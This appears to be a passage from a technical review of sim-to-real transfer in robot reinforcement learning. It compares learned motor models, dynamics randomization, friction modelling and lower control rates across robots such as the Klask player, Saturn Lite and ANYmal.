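Engineers usually combine several remedies on one robot, so when the robot works, they seldom know which remedies it needed. A few teams have tested remedies separately, and their conclusions conflict. One team transferred a policy to hardware using a learned motor model and no randomization. Another found a learned model inadequate and needed randomization, and a third reports that a slow enough policy needs neither.

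### A learned motor model without randomization

Klask is a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnet under the board to slide a striker across the top and hit a ball into the opponent's goal. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays it. Brushless motors without gearboxes drive the magnet, and the policy sends them a speed command 50 times a second.

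With these motors, the striker needs 77 ms to stop from its top speed of 0.5 m/s and another 111 ms to reach the same speed in the opposite direction. The whole reversal takes 188 ms, or about nine policy steps, whereas an ideal motor would finish it almost instantly.

The learned model is a network with three layers of 64 units. It receives the commands and speeds of the last ten steps and predicts the next speed. Ten steps cover 200 ms, slightly longer than a full reversal takes, so the network can learn the delay without a separate setting for it. The training data came from scripted circles, diagonals and sweeps at up to 0.7 m/s. The policy could command at most 0.4 m/s along each axis, so it stayed within the speeds in the training data. The network's typical error was 0.013 m/s on movements kept out of training.

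Policies trained with this model and no randomization worked on the real robot, while those trained with ideal PD motors and randomization failed immediately because the hardware could not follow their commands. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that an accurate model matters more on this robot than broad randomization.

However, the listed randomization ranges cover only friction, the ball's mass and its bounce, none of which makes a motor slower. The test shows that varying the ball does not make up for an inaccurate motor model, but randomizing delays and motor strengths might have worked better. Even the successful policy won only one of ten games against a recreational player and often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm.

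### Static friction on a six-legged robot

Lenovo's 32 kg walking robot, Saturn Lite, has waterproof joints with seals that add friction. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.44 N m of friction in a lower-leg motor, compared with 0.05 N m in a Unitree Go1's. Removing the seals cut the friction by 70%. The researchers call it static friction, but they simulate it as a constant torque that opposes motion, the same term that PACE fits.

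They trained policies in three ways and tested them in a second simulator and on the robot:

| Training method | Second simulator | Real robot, flat ground | Real robot, stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random joint properties, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, fell when walking forward | Not reported |
| Actuator network | Failed | Walked forward unsteadily | Failed |
| Random joint properties and static friction | Jittered, but managed stairs | Walked stably | Succeeded |

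Training the actuator network required recordings of the robot walking, but the only available policy could walk only backward on flat ground. Hu and colleagues think this limited data is why the network failed on stairs. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a network trained on varied movements, such as the one Hwangbo's team built for ANYmal.

Adding friction to the simulator also made the policy harder to train. When every simulated joint had the measured friction, the robot learned to stand still, probably because friction blocked most of the random movements of early training. Adding friction gradually to a trained policy caused severe jitter on the real robot. Drawing the friction at random between zero and 1.2 times the measured value worked, as it left some simulated robots with almost no friction, so they could learn to walk.

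Randomization therefore helped the robot learn as well as making it robust. But randomization was only part of the reason for the success, because the team first had to identify the missing friction, measure it and add it to the simulator.

The measured friction is only 1% of the joint's maximum torque, which seems too little to make a robot fall, but Hu and colleagues measured it with no load on the motor, and friction in loaded gears is usually higher. They report no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the three policies were.

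The policy that did best in the second simulator did worst on the robot, presumably because that simulator also lacked the friction. Testing in a second simulator can therefore make the wrong remedy look best if both simulators omit the same property of the motor.

### Slower policies on ANYmal

In *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022) trained policies for ANYmal C that ran at rates from 5 to 200 Hz. Each policy set target joint angles, and a PD controller tracked them with a stiffness of 80 N m/rad and a damping gain of 2 N m s/rad. The researchers did not randomize the robot's dynamics for these policies.

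A fair comparison required one adjustment to the learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for every step they lie in the future. A 200 Hz policy takes forty times as many steps per second as a 5 Hz one, so with the same γ it would care only about the very near future. The researchers instead set

γ = exp(ln 0.5 / (3f))

where f is the control rate in hertz. A reward three seconds away then counts half as much as an immediate one at every rate.

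They then added delay in simulation until each policy failed:

| Control rate (Hz) | Longest delay tolerated (ms) | The same delay in policy steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 65 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 4 |

On the real robot, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate. The vibration weakened at lower rates, and the researchers recorded none at 25 Hz or below. With an 8 Hz policy, the robot walked at about 1.5 m/s. At 5 Hz it reacted too slowly to recover from unstable positions, so it could only walk slowly.

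All of these policies were trained with an actuator network, so a learned motor model did not prevent the vibration at 200 Hz. The researchers also trained policies without the network, and the robot still walked stably, though less smoothly. Their claim that slow policies need neither actuator modelling nor randomization rests on these trials, for which they give no measurements. Their reward also penalized abrupt commands, so the evidence supports slow control combined with a smoothness penalty, not slow control alone.

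The fast policy struggled partly because it lacked a history of joint readings. In simulation, a 200 Hz policy that could sense the terrain succeeded on stairs in 52% of runs without this history and 88% with it. At 10 Hz, the success rates were 86% without it and 92% with it. This may explain why Hwangbo's team found the history essential at 200 Hz, while Rudin's team did without it at 50 Hz.

### Why a slow policy can tolerate a worse motor model

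A policy can alternate its commands at no more than half its control rate. In a motor with the 7.5 ms delay fitted to ANYmal and a 10 ms torque lag, an 8 Hz policy alternating at its 4 Hz limit produces torque that arrives 25 degrees of a cycle late and keeps 97% of its strength. For a 25 Hz policy alternating at 12.5 Hz, the torque arrives 72 degrees late. For a 200 Hz policy alternating at 100 Hz, it arrives 351 degrees late and keeps only 16% of its strength.

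An ideal simulator has no motor delay at any of these frequencies. The 8 Hz policy therefore never learns to move at a frequency where the simulated motor differs greatly from the real one, while the 200 Hz policy can learn to depend on corrections that the real motor delivers almost a full cycle late.

A slow policy can still command abrupt torques, but it has fewer chances to react to an error and amplify it.

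Gangapurwala and colleagues also point out that at 5 Hz a joint nearly reaches each target before the next one arrives, so the details of its motion hardly affect the next reading. This can't fully explain why the vibration disappears, because it was already gone at 25 Hz, when a joint moves much less of the way to its target between commands. With an assumed inertia of 0.1 kg m² and the damping that PACE fitted to ANYmal, a joint covers 92% of the distance in the 200 ms between commands at 5 Hz, but only 28% in the 40 ms between commands at 25 Hz.

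Slow control also depends on a faster controller at the joint. *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a 200 Hz policy that commanded torques directly and vibrated too much to use on hardware. The remedy was to update the torque more often, using a linear approximation of the network between its evaluations:

τ = A x + b

Here x is the robot's latest state, A measures how the network's output changes with the state, and b is an offset. Updating this formula 40,000 times a second stabilized the robot. The robot was moving a foot along a path, not walking, but the result suggests that a torque policy without a fast joint controller can be too slow.

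Slow updates can also strain the motors. Xie and colleagues trained their Laikago policies to set new targets about 40 times a second. On the real robot, they updated the targets 250 times a second, because the large torque jumps between slow updates could damage the motors, and they added a weak filter. The policies still worked, so a policy trained at a low rate doesn't always have to run at that rate.

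Weddington and colleagues trained their policies for Mini Pupper 2 at 50 Hz and ran them at 25 Hz, because the robot's servos follow commands poorly above about 3 Hz. The LSTM policy's stepping frequency was 5.3 Hz in simulation and 2.8 Hz on the robot, just within the servos' range. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) also lowers the control rate of a soft robot, from the 3,500 Hz of earlier work to 10 Hz, or 2 Hz for tasks with contact, partly because errors build up at high rates.

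### The results side by side

The table includes earlier tests of the same question. "Ideal" means that training used an ideal actuator model or the simulator's default one.

| Robot | Actuators | Policy rate (Hz) | Remedies in training | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | Direct drive | 150–200 | Ideal, random pushes | Poor |
| Minitaur | Direct drive | 150–200 | Motor model, delay, random pushes | Close to simulation |
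| ANYmal, 2019 | Series elastic | 200 | Ideal, random masses | Fell at once |
| ANYmal, 2019 | Series elastic | 200 | Actuator network, random masses | Walked and ran |
| ANYmal, 2025 | Series elastic | Probably 50 | Ideal | Lost its gait in about 3 s |
| ANYmal, 2025 | Series elastic | Probably 50 | Fitted model (PACE) | Walked |
| ANYmal C, 2022 | Series elastic | 200 | Actuator network | Joints vibrated |
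| ANYmal C, 2022 | Series elastic | 25 or less | Ideal, smoothness penalty | Walked, less smoothly |
| Laikago | Geared | About 40 | Ideal, low joint gains | Walked |
| Klask robot | Direct drive | 50 | Ideal, random friction and ball | Failed at once |
| Klask robot | Direct drive | 50 | Learned motor model | Played |
| Saturn Lite | Geared, high friction | Not stated | Random joint properties | Fell when walking forward |
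| Saturn Lite | Geared, high friction | Not stated | The same with static friction | Climbed stairs |
| Mini Pupper 2 | Cheap servos | 50, run at 25 | Modelled delay, memory | Walked |

Randomization failed in these tests when it left out the motor property that was modelled wrongly. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites the Minitaur study as evidence that randomization alone is insufficient, but its comparison groups differed only in random pushes and the simulator. Randomizing the right property can work better. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 ms, the longest delay their policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the real Laikago. Randomizing several properties together lowered the robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

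Even so, randomizing the delay isn't always enough, since it didn't save Laikago's high-gain policies.

Gearing doesn't explain the results well. The ideal model failed on Minitaur and the Klask robot, which have no gearboxes, but worked on Laikago and Berkeley Humanoid, which do. The low-friction Go1 also fits this explanation poorly. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports significant difficulty transferring policies to it before adding an actuator network, even with randomized ground friction, body mass and pushes.

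The ratio of the actuator's response time to the length of a policy step fits the results better. Laikago's delay was under 4 ms, and its policies were trained with steps of about 26 ms. Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 ms lasted two or three policy steps, and the Klask striker needed nine steps to reverse. On ANYmal, a delay of 7.5 ms is 1.5 steps at 200 Hz, 0.4 at 50 Hz and 0.2 at 25 Hz. With an ideal actuator model, the robot fell immediately at 200 Hz, lost its gait after a few seconds at 50 Hz, and walked at 25 Hz.

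Response time does not explain the Saturn Lite case, where the main problem seems to have been friction. The ANYmal pattern also has a serious confound, because the three teams used different joint gains, with damping gains of 0.1, 0.6 and 2 N m s/rad from the fastest policy to the slowest. With an inertia of 0.1 kg m², an ideal joint with these teams' gains would overshoot a new target by 93%, 72% and 30%, respectively. ANYmal's real joints are damped enough to overshoot much less, so the ideal model was probably closest to the real joints in the study where it worked. Training policies at 10 and 200 Hz with the same gains and no actuator network would separate the effect of policy rate from that of the gains.

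More damping doesn't always help. *Tune to Learn* reports that stiff, heavily damped gains gave significantly larger errors on the real robot in all three of its test conditions. But Tao and colleagues set their sprinting record with a stiffness of 160 N m/rad at the hips and knees, the value at which Laikago failed, though they used a different robot, a detailed motor model and a damping gain of 4.9 N m s/rad.

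Most of these teams were testing their own remedy and may have spent less time tuning the alternatives. Few report how many policies they trained or how often each one failed. The CAPS drone flights are also hard to interpret because the reward changed along with the smoothing.

### Several remedies on one robot

Testing several remedies on one robot avoids some of these problems. Tao and colleagues compared motor models on BlackPanther2, but only in simulation, and they applied randomization throughout. In *FinsSim*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on a real underwater robot with eight propellers. The robot had to hold its position at eight points in a pool, staying within 10 cm along each axis and within 10 degrees of its target heading for 10 seconds.

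| Training simulator | Points held | Position error (cm) | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted water model and propeller lag | 7 of 8 | 7.7 | 6.5° |
| The same with randomization | 7 of 8 | 9.2 | 5.4° |
| Fitted water model, no propeller lag | 6 of 8 | 5.5 | 3.8° |
| Simplified water model | 0 of 8 | 59.8 | 23.4° |
| Simplified water model with randomization | 0 of 8 | 60.9 | 5.5° |

Without the simulated lag, the robot lost one point but had smaller average errors, so Zhang and colleagues call the benefit of modelling the lag inconclusive. The simulator without lag was only partly idealized, because it kept the measured relationship between propeller speed and thrust. The robot's electronics also controlled propeller speed with feedback, and holding still in water requires few fast corrections. Leaving out the lag would probably harm a running robot's performance more.

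Randomization didn't make up for the simplified water model, and it made little difference with the fitted model when the robot had to hold position. But when the robot had to follow a path, randomization reduced its horizontal error from 13.5 to 6.8 cm on a straight line and from 16.3 to 5.1 cm on a figure of eight. Zhang and colleagues report results from only one training seed and say the effect of randomization varied between seeds, so a difference of one point out of eight could easily be chance.
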